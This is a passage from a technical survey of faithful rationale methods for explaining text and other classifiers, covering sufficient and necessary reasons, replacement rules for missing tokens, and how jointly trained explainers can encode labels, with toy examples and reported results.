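and the label is negative when the score is below 0. "Good" adds 2 by itself, "not" and "good" together subtract 2, and "dull" subtracts 1. "Not" does nothing without "good". There are only eight possible inputs:

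| Tokens present | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | positive |
| good | +2 | positive |
| not | 0 | positive |
| dull | −1 | negative |
| good, not | −2 | negative |
| good, dull | +1 | positive |
| not, dull | −1 | negative |
| good, not, dull | −3 | negative |

The input to explain has all three tokens and a score of −3. If blanks replace the tokens outside the rationale, the smallest rationale that keeps the label is {dull}, with a score of −1. But adding "good" without "not" raises the score to +1 and flips the label, so {dull} is enough only in some contexts.

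Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, distinguish three conditions. A baseline sufficient reason keeps the label when one fixed blank replaces the complement. A probabilistic sufficient reason keeps it in at least a share $1 - \delta$ of contexts sampled from some distribution. A robust sufficient reason keeps it in every context within some domain. Suppose that the sampler makes each missing token present or absent with equal probability. The candidates then compare as follows:

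| Rationale | Label kept with blanks? | Share of sampled contexts that keep it | Label kept in every context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {dull} | yes | 75% | no |
| {not} | no | 75% | no |
| {good, dull} | no | 50% | no |
| {not, good} | yes | 100% | yes |
| {not, dull} | yes | 100% | yes |

A rationale that works in every context also passes the blank and sampled tests. The sampled test is usually stricter than the blank test because it covers more contexts, but how strict it is depends on $\delta$. At $\delta = 0.25$ it accepts {not}, which fails the blank test because its score alone is exactly 0. At any smaller $\delta$ it accepts only rationales that work in every context. Adding a token can also make a rationale fail the weaker tests. In the table, {dull} passes the blank test but {good, dull} fails it.

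### Minimal sufficient reasons

{not, good} and {not, dull} each guarantee the label whatever happens to the remaining token, and removing a token from either set breaks that guarantee, so each is a minimal sufficient reason. Shih, Choi and Darwiche introduced the idea as the prime-implicant explanation in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018), borrowing a term from Boolean logic for a condition that guarantees a result and has no redundant part. Darwiche and Hirth called it a sufficient reason in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020), and *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) notes that the two definitions are equivalent. Other researchers call it an "abductive explanation". *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021), however, uses "minimal sufficient reason" only for the shortest one. Both sets here have two tokens, so they meet either definition.

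Darwiche and Hirth prove that every decision has at least one such reason. A decision may have more than one, as the example shows, and an explainer that outputs a single mask has to select only one unless its developers train it to recover several.

Finding these reasons is easy for some models. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) defines them for a linear classifier whose features range from 0 to 1, as part of a method for explaining vision models. With a linear score, setting each free feature separately to its most damaging value gives the worst context. This fails when features interact, as in the three-token model, where "good" raises the score if "not" is absent and lowers it if "not" is present.

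Neural networks contain many such interactions. For networks with ReLU activations, a common design, Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete even with a single blank. They also prove that the sampled and every-context versions belong to complexity classes that most theorists believe are harder. Even checking one candidate set in every context is difficult. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, five tokens outside the set have more than $10^{22}$ possible replacements.

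Training therefore has to approximate the every-context condition, usually by searching for a bad context and penalising the result:

$$\max_u \, D\big(f(x) \,\|\, f(x^{C \leftarrow u})\big)$$

Bassan and colleagues did this for images. They held the rationale fixed and changed the other pixels with an adversarial attack, which follows the gradient towards the most damaging change. A low loss then means that the attack found no counterexample, though one may still exist. For text they used only the two weaker conditions, with BERT's mask symbol as the blank and random words as the samples. On film reviews, the blank version kept 29% of the tokens and preserved the label in 98% of test cases, while the sampled version kept 50% and preserved it in 96%. They attribute the sampled version's longer rationales to its harder test.

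On images of handwritten digits the order reversed: the explanations kept 24% of pixels with the fixed blank and less than 1% with random values. Bassan and colleagues suspect that the blank pushed the network towards unfamiliar inputs. Their network learns both to predict and to explain, so it can also learn to tolerate a particular replacement. A frozen model can't adapt this way, so its rationales may need to be longer.

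### When invariance and necessity disagree

If only the label counts, {not, good} and {not, dull} both satisfy invariance. The necessity term ranks {not, dull} higher because deleting it flips the label. Only "good" remains, and the score is +2. Deleting {not, good} leaves only "dull", so the score is −1 and the label stays negative.

If the size of the change counts as well, the invariance term prefers the other rationale. With the change in score standing in for the divergence:

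| Rationale | Change when the complement goes | Change when the rationale goes |
|---|---|---|
| {not, good} | 1 | 2 |
| {not, dull} | 2 | 5 |

A developer who minimises the first change minus $\beta$ times the other gets {not, good} when $\beta$ is below 1/3 and {not, dull} when it is above. The model is the same in both cases, so the difference in selected tokens comes entirely from the weight $\beta$.

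Deleting more tokens can also restore a decision that a smaller deletion broke. Deleting "not" alone flips the label, because "good" and "dull" together score +1, but deleting "good" as well flips it back. One way around this is to look for the smallest sets of tokens where some change breaks the decision, which *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) calls necessary reasons. In the three-token model they are {not} and {good, dull}, and each overlaps with both minimal sufficient reasons. Necessary reasons always overlap with every sufficient reason, because a change that leaves one sufficient reason intact can't break the decision. In that paper's admissions example, an applicant's rejection has two sufficient reasons. One combines an SAT score below 1450, a medium GPA and a failed interview, and the other combines a failed essay with the failed interview. The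 interview appears in both, so it is a necessary reason by itself.

Researchers also disagree about how removing the rationale should change the output. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* requires the remaining output to be close to a baseline, the model's average output when none of the input's features are fixed, rather than to change as much as possible. If blanks replace removed tokens in the three-token model, the baseline score is 0. Deleting {not, good} leaves −1 and deleting {not, dull} leaves +2, so this definition ranks {not, good} higher, the opposite of the deletion test. Averaging over all contexts instead of using blanks reverses the ranking again. A necessity score therefore means little unless its user knows both the target output and the replacement rule.

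The same paper combines sufficiency and necessity in a weighted sum:

$$\alpha \, \Delta_{\text{suf}} + (1 - \alpha) \, \Delta_{\text{nec}}$$

Both parts are distances, so a low total limits each of them. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a total of 0.05, neither can exceed 0.1. In one experiment, explainers for a frozen smile classifier were trained on either sufficiency or necessity alone. The sufficiency explainer selected only the smile, while the necessity explainer also selected features such as the dimples and eyes. When an image generator filled in the area the sufficiency explainer had selected, it kept drawing a smile, and the classifier still detected one. The generator may have used the dimples to redraw the smile, so this result does not show that the classifier itself relies on them.

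Results on brain scans are a better argument for necessity. For a frozen classifier that detects bleeding, masks optimised for sufficiency highlighted one or two of the bleeds in a scan but never all of them. Masks optimised for necessity covered at least part of every bleed, because any bleed left visible could sustain the prediction. When evidence is redundant, a sufficiency loss with a size penalty gives no incentive to select more than one piece.

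Liang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation*, added a related term to an objective like L2X's. It subtracts the information that the complement still carries about *f*'s output:

$$\max \; I(X_S; Y) - I(X_{\setminus S}; Y)$$

One network learns to predict *f*'s output from the rationale, and an adversary learns to predict it from the complement. The explainer trains in alternation with these two, learning selections that make the first network more accurate and the adversary less accurate. The explainer also receives *f*'s output, which De Cao and colleagues tried to withhold from theirs.

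This training never runs *f* on an altered sentence. It measures how much information the complement contains about the output, but *f* may not use that information. Suppose *f* relies only on "Marlowe", but reviews that mention Marlowe usually contain "superb". The adversary can then predict the output from "superb", so training pushes the explainer to include a word that *f* doesn't use. Deleting "superb" and running *f* would show that the word has no effect.

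### How stability can hide a change of reasons

A stability term is meant to address a fault in post-hoc explanation methods. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) showed that small changes to an input could significantly change the explanation of a model's prediction while barely changing the prediction itself. Users have good reason to doubt explanations that differ this much between nearly identical inputs.

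But the tokens a model relies on can change even when its prediction does not. Removing "dull" from the three-token input leaves the label negative, but then only {not, good} guarantees it. Removing "good" instead also leaves the label negative, but then only {not, dull} guarantees it. An explainer that chose {not, good} for the full input therefore has to switch when "good" is removed, and one that chose {not, dull} has to switch when "dull" is removed. A stability term penalises both switches, although both are correct.

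This matters most when the edit concerns something users want to know about. *Towards Robust Interpretability* compares explanations for two people in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, who differ only in whether their record lists them as African American. The two explanations became more consistent when training included a stability penalty. The predictor was also trained under that penalty, so it may have learned to treat the two people more alike. If a frozen model scored them differently because of race, the same penalty would push an explainer towards explanations that hide race's effect.

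A moderate penalty may still help by removing noise. In a simulation, *Show or Suppress?* (2021) regularised a LIME explainer for uncertain inputs. As the weight on the penalty increased, stability kept rising, but faithfulness improved at first and then fell.

### Necessity and sufficiency in hate-speech classifiers

The scores used so far measure how much an output changes. Judea Pearl's theory of causation instead defines probabilities that a change would occur, which *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) applies to model explanations:

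$$\text{nec} = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y) \qquad \text{suf} = P(y_x \mid x', y')$$

Necessity is the probability that changing the feature *x* would change the prediction *y*, among cases that have both. Sufficiency is the probability that adding *x* would produce *y*, among cases that have neither.

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, estimated both for individual words in hate speech. In "I hate women", a good classifier should treat "women" as necessary, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should not treat the word as sufficient, because mentioning women is not hateful. The estimate takes three steps and trains no explainer:

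1. Mask random subsets of the tokens. To score the necessity of "women", every subset includes the word. To score its sufficiency, every subset leaves it out.
2. Fill each gap with one to seven tokens from a language model. Balkır and colleagues fine-tuned this model only on text labelled as neutral. Otherwise it might have seen "women" and written something hateful around it, and the word would have received the blame.
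3. Run the classifier on the results. Necessity is a weighted average of how often the prediction changes. Sufficiency is a weighted average of how often the text still counts as hateful, minus a baseline.

In the necessity score, a version with *k* changed tokens gets a weight proportional to 1/*k*, because changing one word gives better evidence about that word than changing six. In the sufficiency score, the weight is one over the number of tokens left intact. The method needed about 100 altered versions for each token. It also simplifies Pearl's definitions, which are conditional probabilities, by not restricting the cases to those that meet the conditions.

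They trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets, with labels for either hate speech or abuse in general. They then scored "women" and "Muslims" in openly hateful sentences from a test suite called HateCheck, and asked whether sufficiency could predict mistakes on different sentences, which mentioned the same groups neutrally or positively:

| Classifier | Sufficiency, "women" | Harmless sentences flagged, women | Sufficiency, "Muslims" | Harmless sentences flagged, Muslims |
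|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

The ordering isn't perfect, but every word with a sufficiency above 0.7 had a false-alarm rate of at least 36%, and every word below 0.4 had a rate of 2%. This is useful evidence because it compares the scores with the classifiers' behaviour on new sentences, without relying on human opinion about the right rationale.

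Necessity predicted another kind of mistake, which was to flag insults aimed at objects such as cauliflower. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest average necessity for the two words (0.54 for "women" and 0.65 for "Muslims") and flagged 37% of these insults. The Vidgen hate classifier had the highest (0.96 and 0.97) and flagged none. A single importance score can miss such differences between classifiers. SHAP gave "Muslims" a score of 0.39 in the Founta abuse classifier and 0.37 in the Davidson one, but the Founta classifier flagged 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims and the Davidson classifier flagged 22%.

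### A trained explainer with a necessity loss

Balkır and colleagues repeat their perturbations for every sentence. *Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses necessity to train an explainer for a frozen classifier of time series, such as heart recordings. Its method, TimePNS, is named after Pearl's probability of necessity and sufficiency. For a mask, this is the probability that both keeping the selected parts preserves the predicted class and replacing them changes it. With blanks as replacements in the three-token model, {not, dull} scores 1 and {not, good} scores 0.

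They motivate the method with a classifier that detects heart attacks from an electrocardiogram. One segment of the signal rises, and a related segment in the opposing leads falls. Either segment alone can preserve the prediction, but masking the rise flips it and masking the fall does not. The rest of the recording must therefore matter too, because if the fall guaranteed the prediction in every context, masking the rise could never flip it. When two separate pieces of evidence each guarantee an output, neither is necessary, and only a rationale that includes part of both can pass a necessity test.

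Ma and colleagues found that optimising the joint probability directly took too much computation, so they split training into two stages. In the first, the explainer learns a mask with an ordinary sufficiency loss. Values drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the training data replace whatever the mask removes, and two penalties keep the selection small and smooth over time. At the same time, an encoder and decoder learn to describe the series by a few hidden factors and how they influence each other. These factors belong to the separate encoder and are not *f*'s hidden states.

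The second stage uses them to measure necessity. The code sets one factor *k* at one time $\tau$ to a reference value, works out the effect on later factors, decodes the result into an altered series $x^{(\tau,k)}$, and runs *f* on it. The necessity of that factor is the drop in the predicted class's probability, with any rise counted as zero:

$$\Delta p_{\tau,k} = \max\big(0,\; f_c(x) - f_c(x^{(\tau,k)})\big)$$

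A small network, the gate, learns how much of each factor to keep. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{necessity}} = L_{\text{clf}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{align}}$$

where $L_{\text{clf}}$ penalises the gate when the series decoded from the kept factors no longer gets *f*'s original label. $L_{\text{align}}$ is one minus the correlation, over time, between the gate's values and the measured drops. The gate's output then feeds into the explainer and refines its mask. This happens only for inputs whose first-stage mask already preserves the prediction.

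Changing factors instead of raw values keeps the altered series realistic, because a change at one moment carries over into later ones. The necessity signal then also depends on how well the encoder has learned the data. If the encoder has the influences wrong, the signal reflects *f*'s actual response to the wrong alteration.

On three synthetic datasets, Ma and colleagues compared the selections with the regions that determine each label. AUPRC below summarises precision and recall together, and AUR summarises recall alone. Higher is better for both:

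| Dataset | AUPRC, TimePNS | AUPRC, best rival | AUR, TimePNS | AUR, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqComb-MV | 0.746 | 0.688 | 0.316 | 0.429 |
| LowVar | 0.919 | 0.896 | 0.803 | 0.900 |
| FreqShapes | 0.857 | 0.832 | 0.640 | 0.643 |

TimePNS ranked the relevant points best overall but never had the highest recall. On three real datasets, it did best at preserving the prediction when the classifier was given only the selected points, and at destroying it when those points were removed. The second training stage improved both results. In one recording from an epilepsy dataset, several methods each selected half of the signal, and each half was enough to preserve the prediction. Removing the half chosen by TimeX, an earlier explainer trained for consistency with the model's behaviour, lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.001, while removing the half chosen by TimePNS lowered it by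 0.740.

The epilepsy case is a single example, and the tests on real data measure quantities similar to those TimePNS trains on, so success on them is partly expected. The synthetic tests are more independent, but their correct regions come from the process that generated the labels, and a classifier can learn to use something else. Ma and colleagues also list the amount of computation needed for repeated interventions as a limitation.

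### Causes of the label and causes of the output

Many papers on "causal" rationales look for the words that cause the true label. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) points out that in a collection of beer reviews, annotators rate the smell by reading the comments on aroma. Comments on taste correlate with that rating but don't influence it.

Such a correlation can be strong. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) gives a toy example with two features, only one of which causes the label. A hidden factor matches each feature 90% of the time, and the causal feature matches the label 90% of the time. If the non-causal feature is 1, the hidden factor is 1 with probability 0.9, so the causal feature is 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the label is 1 with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756. A classifier that reads only the non-causal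 feature is therefore right about three-quarters of the time.

The taste comments are the whole explanation of that classifier's output because they cause it. They don't cause the label, so they are a distraction for anyone studying how people rate beer.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, want the causes of the label. Their causal rationalization trains a selector together with a predictor that sees only the selected tokens. For each selected token *j*, they estimate a lower bound on its probability of being necessary and sufficient, given the other selections:

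$$\max\big(0,\; P(y \mid z) - P(y \mid z^{(j)})\big)$$

Here *y* is the true label, *z* is the selection, and $z^{(j)}$ is the same selection without token *j*. If dropping a token lowers the label's probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the bound is 0.4. The training loss rewards high values of the bound and, as usual, penalizes wrong predictions and long rationales. To save computation, it tests only a random sample of the selected tokens.

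To test whether this avoids shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues inserted punctuation at the start of beer reviews, adding a comma to 80% of positive reviews and a full stop to 80% of negative ones. For the aroma rating, two standard methods selected the inserted mark in over 97% of cases, compared with 38% for causal rationalization. For the palate rating (the beer's feel in the mouth), the figures were 56% and 23% for the standard methods and 3% for causal rationalization.

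A lower figure is better here because the predictor sees only what the selector keeps, so without the comma it has to use the review. For a frozen model that relies on the comma, the same figure would mean that the explainer fails to show the shortcut.

*Interventional Rationalization* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also trains both parts on the true label. In one example, a defendant punched the victim and then tried to resuscitate him, but the victim later died in hospital. The correct charge is manslaughter. Intentional homicide is more common in the data and often appears with words about violence and death, so a network can learn to predict it from those words alone. The paper treats this as confounding, meaning that a common cause makes the text, the rationale and the label correlate. It corrects for this with a standard adjustment from causal inference, using the set of possible charges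 as a partial stand-in for the common cause. The adjustment is meant to produce a system that uses the words showing negligence. If a frozen classifier ignored those words, an explanation that highlighted them would misrepresent how the classifier made its decision.

The two goals also need different evidence. Nobody can rewrite a past review and ask its annotator to rate it again, so Zhang and colleagues have to assume, among other things, that the text contains all the relevant information. We can measure how a frozen model responds to a particular change, because it can be run again on any altered input.

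Their formula also works for this purpose if *f* replaces the trained predictor and *f*'s own label replaces the true one. It then becomes a necessity term that removes one token at a time, and a comma can score highly if *f* relies on it. The term misses repeated evidence. If a rationale contains both "superb" and "wonderful" and either is enough for the same output, removing one doesn't change the output, so both words score zero.

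## How to score an input with tokens missing

Both losses need *f*'s output on inputs with tokens missing, but *f* was trained on complete reviews. When it receives "Marlowe" and seven blanks, its output may have little to do with how it classifies a real review. Developers can look for a replacement rule that disturbs *f* as little as possible, but no rule makes a mostly blank review look normal. They can score the rationale with a second network trained on incomplete inputs, but that network can learn to predict the answer from the positions of the kept tokens. They can also train *f* itself on incomplete inputs, but this changes the model that users wanted to understand.

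### Replacement rules

Suppose that the rationale is "Marlowe" and the other seven words have to go:

| Rule | What *f* receives | Assumption | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The single word "Marlowe" | A shortened text is still a normal input | The remaining words close up and can form a new phrase |
| Mask symbol | "Marlowe" among seven mask symbols | *f* treats the symbol as missing information | *f* may have seen few mask symbols, or none, while learning the task |
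| Zero vector | "Marlowe" among seven vectors of zeros | Zero means absence | *f* may respond to zeros as it would to a word |
| Learned vector | "Marlowe" among seven copies of one trained vector | A vector that preserves predictions is neutral | The vector can itself be evidence for a class |
| Sampled words | For example, "The last act sags and Marlowe is fine" | The sampler writes realistic reviews | The new words bring evidence of their own |

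Deleting tokens can reverse a sentence's meaning. Without "dull", "it" and the second "is", "The plot is not dull, it is great" becomes "The plot is not great". Replacing tokens with a mask symbol keeps the remaining words apart, and models like BERT are pretrained with that symbol. But *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) points out that pretraining usually masks only 12% or 15% of tokens. A test of a short rationale may mask 90%. Fine-tuning on complete texts can also make a model lose what it learned about the symbol in pretraining.

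A learned vector can produce the right output by itself, which is why DiffMask's rationales were empty when its vector was trained on a single sentence. Sharing one vector across all inputs makes this harder, but if most training reviews are positive, a vector that pushes *f* towards "positive" will still preserve most predictions.

Sampled words make the most natural text, but the sampler's knowledge of language affects the score. If reviews that mention Marlowe tend to be favourable, a good language model will fill the gap in "Marlowe is ..." with praise. *f* then stays positive, and the score attributes the effect of the praise to the name. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that most attribution methods measure associations relative to some reference distribution, and that these are causal effects only under assumptions about the data that researchers rarely state.

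Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared all of these rules except the learned vector. They added a rule of their own, which leaves the tokens in place but stops the model from attending to them. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, on sentences from film reviews (SST-2), and ten more of each on SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Then they removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how far accuracy fell. They removed the same tokens under every rule, so any difference in accuracy comes from the rule.

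Mask symbols and blocked attention did best. With BERT on the film reviews, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero vectors than with mask symbols. With RoBERTa, it was up to 4.72 points lower with deletion than with blocked attention. Filling the gaps with sampled words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best rule, even though the method averaged over several ways of filling them. This result is hard to interpret, because a language model that rewrites 80% of a favourable review may produce an unfavourable one, and a change in *f*'s output would then be correct.

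Sampled words suit an invariance term well because the developer wants to measure this sensitivity to new words. A sufficiency loss measures how well *f* predicts from the rationale alone, so the replacement should add no evidence. Mask symbols and blocked attention come closest to this, but they still give *f* an input unlike its training data.

### Accidents of training

Hase and colleagues argue that scores on inputs with tokens missing partly reflect accidents of training. In their example, developers train BERT to rate single words using a sentiment dictionary, then explain its ratings by masking. Masking a one-word input always leaves just the mask symbol, so every explanation depends on the model's output for that symbol. Because the dictionary doesn't contain the symbol, this output depends largely on the model's starting point, random seed and settings such as the strength of regularisation,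 and very little on what the model learned about sentiment.

The effect is partial in longer texts. Two copies of the Marlowe classifier, for example, might differ only in their random seed. Both give the full sentence a positive probability of 0.92, but when the seven tokens other than "Marlowe" are replaced with mask symbols, one gives 0.89 and the other 0.55. Their sufficiency scores are therefore 0.03 and 0.37. Both copies may rely on the name and differ only in how they respond to a row of mask symbols, even though the scores make it look as if only one relies on it.

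Hase and colleagues call explanations like these "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg, because people expect an explanation to convey what the model learned from its data, and these partly convey something else. They don't accept the more common complaint that nobody can tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the input was strange. They reply that a particular trained model's output clearly changed because someone replaced the tokens, and that a model that found the masked input familiar would be a different model.

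However, a random seed can also affect which tokens a model really relies on. One copy might learn to use "Marlowe" and another "superb", and faithful explanations of the two should then differ. The seed's effect is unwanted only when it comes from how the model responds to inputs it never learned to handle, and a score from a single copy can't distinguish the two effects.

### A new predictor can learn a code

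L2X avoids running *f* on incomplete inputs by training its own predictor *q* alongside the explainer. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that the explainer can then pass the label to *q* through its choice of which tokens to keep, a failure called encoding. For example, an explainer could keep the first word of a review, "The", when the label is positive and the second word, "first", when it is negative. Neither word has anything to do with the quality of the film, but *q* would soon learn to predict the label from the position of the kept word, and the loss would fall almost to zero.

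Joint training provably favours explainers that encode the class in their choice of features. If the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than features, and the loss penalises every feature kept, then the best explainer keeps at most one feature per input. It assigns a position to each class, works out the input's class itself and keeps only the feature in that class's position. A rationale that keeps two features because the label depends on both has a higher loss. When the label is uncertain, different selections can represent different degrees of confidence, and a 231-word review has about $10^{17}$ possible ten-word selections.

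On images of handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy while keeping one pixel out of 784, compared with 97.8% for a model that received the whole image. One pixel's brightness can't identify a digit because many digits share it, but L2X can encode the digit in its choice of pixel. For each method, Jethani and colleagues chose the smallest selection that kept accuracy within 5% of the full model's. This rule favours such encoding, and L2X might encode less if it were allowed 100 pixels. Still, a user who wanted the shortest sufficient rationale would apply much the same rule.

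Joint training also leaves out features that only decide which other features matter, which Jethani and colleagues call control-flow features. In their example, a patient has chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to the patient's risk of death. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause and a chest X-ray may be more useful. An explainer can use the troponin value to choose the relevant image, then leave troponin out of the rationale. This does not hurt the prediction, because the choice of image reveals whether troponin was abnormal, but a doctor reading the rationale does not learn that troponin mattered. Jethani and colleagues prove that, with a size penalty, the best jointly trained explainer omits such features when the label comes from a branching process like this one.

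### REAL-X and EVAL-X

Their remedy is to train the predictor on random masks. For each input, a coin flip decides whether to keep each feature, giving a mask *r*. The predictor *q* and the explainer *g* then have separate objectives:

$$\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, \mathbb{E}_{r} \, \log q_y(x_r)$$

$$\max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y} \left[ \log q_y(x_R) - \lambda |R| \right] \quad \text{with } R = g(x)$$

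Here *y* is the label and $|R|$ is the number of features kept. Because the coin flips ignore the input, the first word is just as likely to be kept in a positive review as in a negative one, so *q* cannot learn to infer the label from which positions are kept. If training succeeds completely, *q* gives the true probability of each label given the values it sees. REAL-X uses this predictor to train an explainer. EVAL-X trains the same kind of predictor separately, to score rationales from any method. To explain a fixed model *f*, one would draw *y* from *f*'s output, but the experiments used the datasets' own labels.

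Jethani and colleagues compared REAL-X with three jointly trained methods: L2X, a method called INVASE that penalises size, and BASE-X, a control that they built with REAL-X's optimiser and penalty. On the digits, the jointly trained methods looked accurate until EVAL-X scored their selections:

| Method | Accuracy, own predictor | Accuracy, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
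| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

An accuracy of 11.4% is about what guessing among ten digits would give. BASE-X had learned to signal some 1s and 7s by selecting almost nothing.

The control-flow tests used three synthetic datasets with eleven features, where the sign of the eleventh determines which group of the others sets the label. REAL-X always kept the eleventh feature, while the other methods kept it in 24% to 62% of cases. However, 3% to 11% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1% to 3% for INVASE.

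The chest X-ray task was to detect an enlarged heart. L2X had 75.0% accuracy with its own predictor but 54.0% under EVAL-X, and chance on this task is about 50%. Two radiologists ranked the methods' selections for 50 X-rays by whether they were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and the runner-up had 2.29. This ranking tests plausibility, as does any comparison with human judgement.

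Scoring with EVAL-X favors REAL-X, whose predictor is trained the same way. The coin flips used in training also rarely produce very small selections. From 784 pixels they keep about 392, and almost always between 350 and 434, so EVAL-X, like an ordinary classifier, is effectively untrained on inputs that show a single pixel. Jethani and colleagues found that EVAL-X's scores were similar to those from separate models trained on each subset of features, but that check is practical only when there are few features.

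A more serious problem for anyone explaining a fixed model is that EVAL-X scores a different model. Hase and colleagues object that its scores may not reflect whether a rationale is faithful to the model that made the prediction. Even a perfect predictor of *f*'s output would not solve this, because it could use words that *f* ignores but that usually appear alongside the words *f* relies on, as the adversary trained by Liang and colleagues did.

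### A definition of encoding

REAL-X rules out codes that the predictor has to learn, but its explainer can still encode. To show this, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, first had to define the term. Let $E_R$ be the event that the explainer selects the set *R*. A method encodes if, for some selections that it actually makes,

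$$P(y \mid x_R, E_R) \neq P(y \mid x_R)$$

An explainer encodes when its choice of tokens carries information about the label beyond what the tokens themselves carry. An explainer that always keeps the first three words never encodes, because its choice is the same for every input. It may be useless, but its rationales won't mislead readers about where the information came from.

One of their examples uses three fair coins, *a*, *b* and *c*, each 0 or 1. When *c* is 1, the label matches *a* with probability 0.9, and when *c* is 0, it matches *b* with probability 0.9. An explainer keeps *a* when *c* is 1 and *b* when *c* is 0, and never keeps *c*. Suppose a reader sees only that *a* is 1. Half the time the label depends on *a*, and half the time *a* is irrelevant, so the label is 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. But a reader who also knows that the explainer chose to show *a*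 can infer that *c* is 1, which raises the probability to 0.9.

EVAL-X doesn't reliably penalise this. Its score is the average log-probability of the label given the kept values. For the three coins it comes to:

- −0.33 for keeping *c* and whichever coin matters
- −0.44 for the encoding explainer
- −0.61 for always keeping *a*

Puli and colleagues prove that an explainer with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. That holds in this example, where keeping both coins scores best. But if the rationale may contain only one coin, keeping both is not allowed, and the encoding explainer scores higher than the one that always keeps *a*. Explainers used in practice nearly always have a limit or penalty on rationale size.

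They confirmed this with REAL-X. When it could keep only one feature of a simulated dataset, it used the hidden switch to choose which one, as in the coin example, on at least 80% of inputs. In an image task it did so on every input. Jethani and colleagues found that REAL-X always kept the control-flow feature, but that result therefore depends on letting it select enough features to include that one.

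Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from EVAL-X:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha \, I(E_R; y \mid x_R)$$

The last factor is the mutual information between the choice and the label once the values are known, and it is zero only when the explainer doesn't encode. For the three coins it is 0.10. At $\alpha = 20$, the setting in their experiments, the encoding explainer's score falls to −2.48. When the label is binary and balanced, an explainer that doesn't encode can't score below −0.69, so a lower score is a sign of encoding.

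In the image task, each picture has a colour patch that determines which of two animals, both visible, sets the label "cat" or "dog":

| What the explainer keeps | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal it points to | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| The same animal patch every time | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| The animal the colour points to, without the colour | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| A patch whose position signals the label | −0.69 | −5.95 |

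STRIPE-X ranks both honest explainers first. However, it depends on two learned estimates, and if they are poor, a large $\alpha$ can make an honest explainer rank low.

### What freezing the model prevents

Computing the sufficiency loss on *f* itself has a clear advantage over L2X's loss, because a frozen *f* can't learn a code. Suppose the explainer keeps only "The" for every positive review. *f* then receives "The" and seven mask symbols, and its weights don't adapt to the convention. If it gives "positive" a probability of 0.55, the sufficiency loss stays high, and training pushes the explainer to select better tokens.

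Other kinds of encoding remain possible. Puli and colleagues discuss reviews that combine a sentence such as "The movie was not great" with a remark about a terrible day. A classifier may label such a review negative because of "not great", but "terrible" alone can produce a more confident negative prediction. An explainer that has determined the label can therefore lower its loss by keeping "terrible", even though the word describes the day.

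An explainer can also pass a sufficiency test while omitting control flow, the text that determines which other words matter. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, an open language model, to classify short reviews and list every word it had relied on. One review was "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "That is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". Llama 3 listed "hollow" in the first case and "resplendent" in the second. In more than 70% of reviews, it named the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective that was. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78. A trained explainer for a frozen classifier could make the same omission and pass, since the classifier would still give "resplendent" among mask symbols a positive label. An invariance term can detect the omission, because replacing the second sentence with "That is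 it" flips the classifier's output.

Freezing *f* also lets the explainer exploit *f*'s behaviour on odd inputs. A 200-token review has $2^{200}$ possible masks, and the gradient through *f* leads the explainer towards masks that produce the right output for any reason. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, say that optimising an input for a particular output generally creates artefacts. They argue that training on many texts reduces the problem, because accidental patterns differ from text to text while real evidence recurs. Their results fit this argument. On film reviews, a method that searches for a mask separately for each text had a comprehensiveness of 0.478, while a network that learned from that method's rationales had 0.652 on the same classifier. On scientific abstracts the gain was smaller, from 0.459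 to 0.503.

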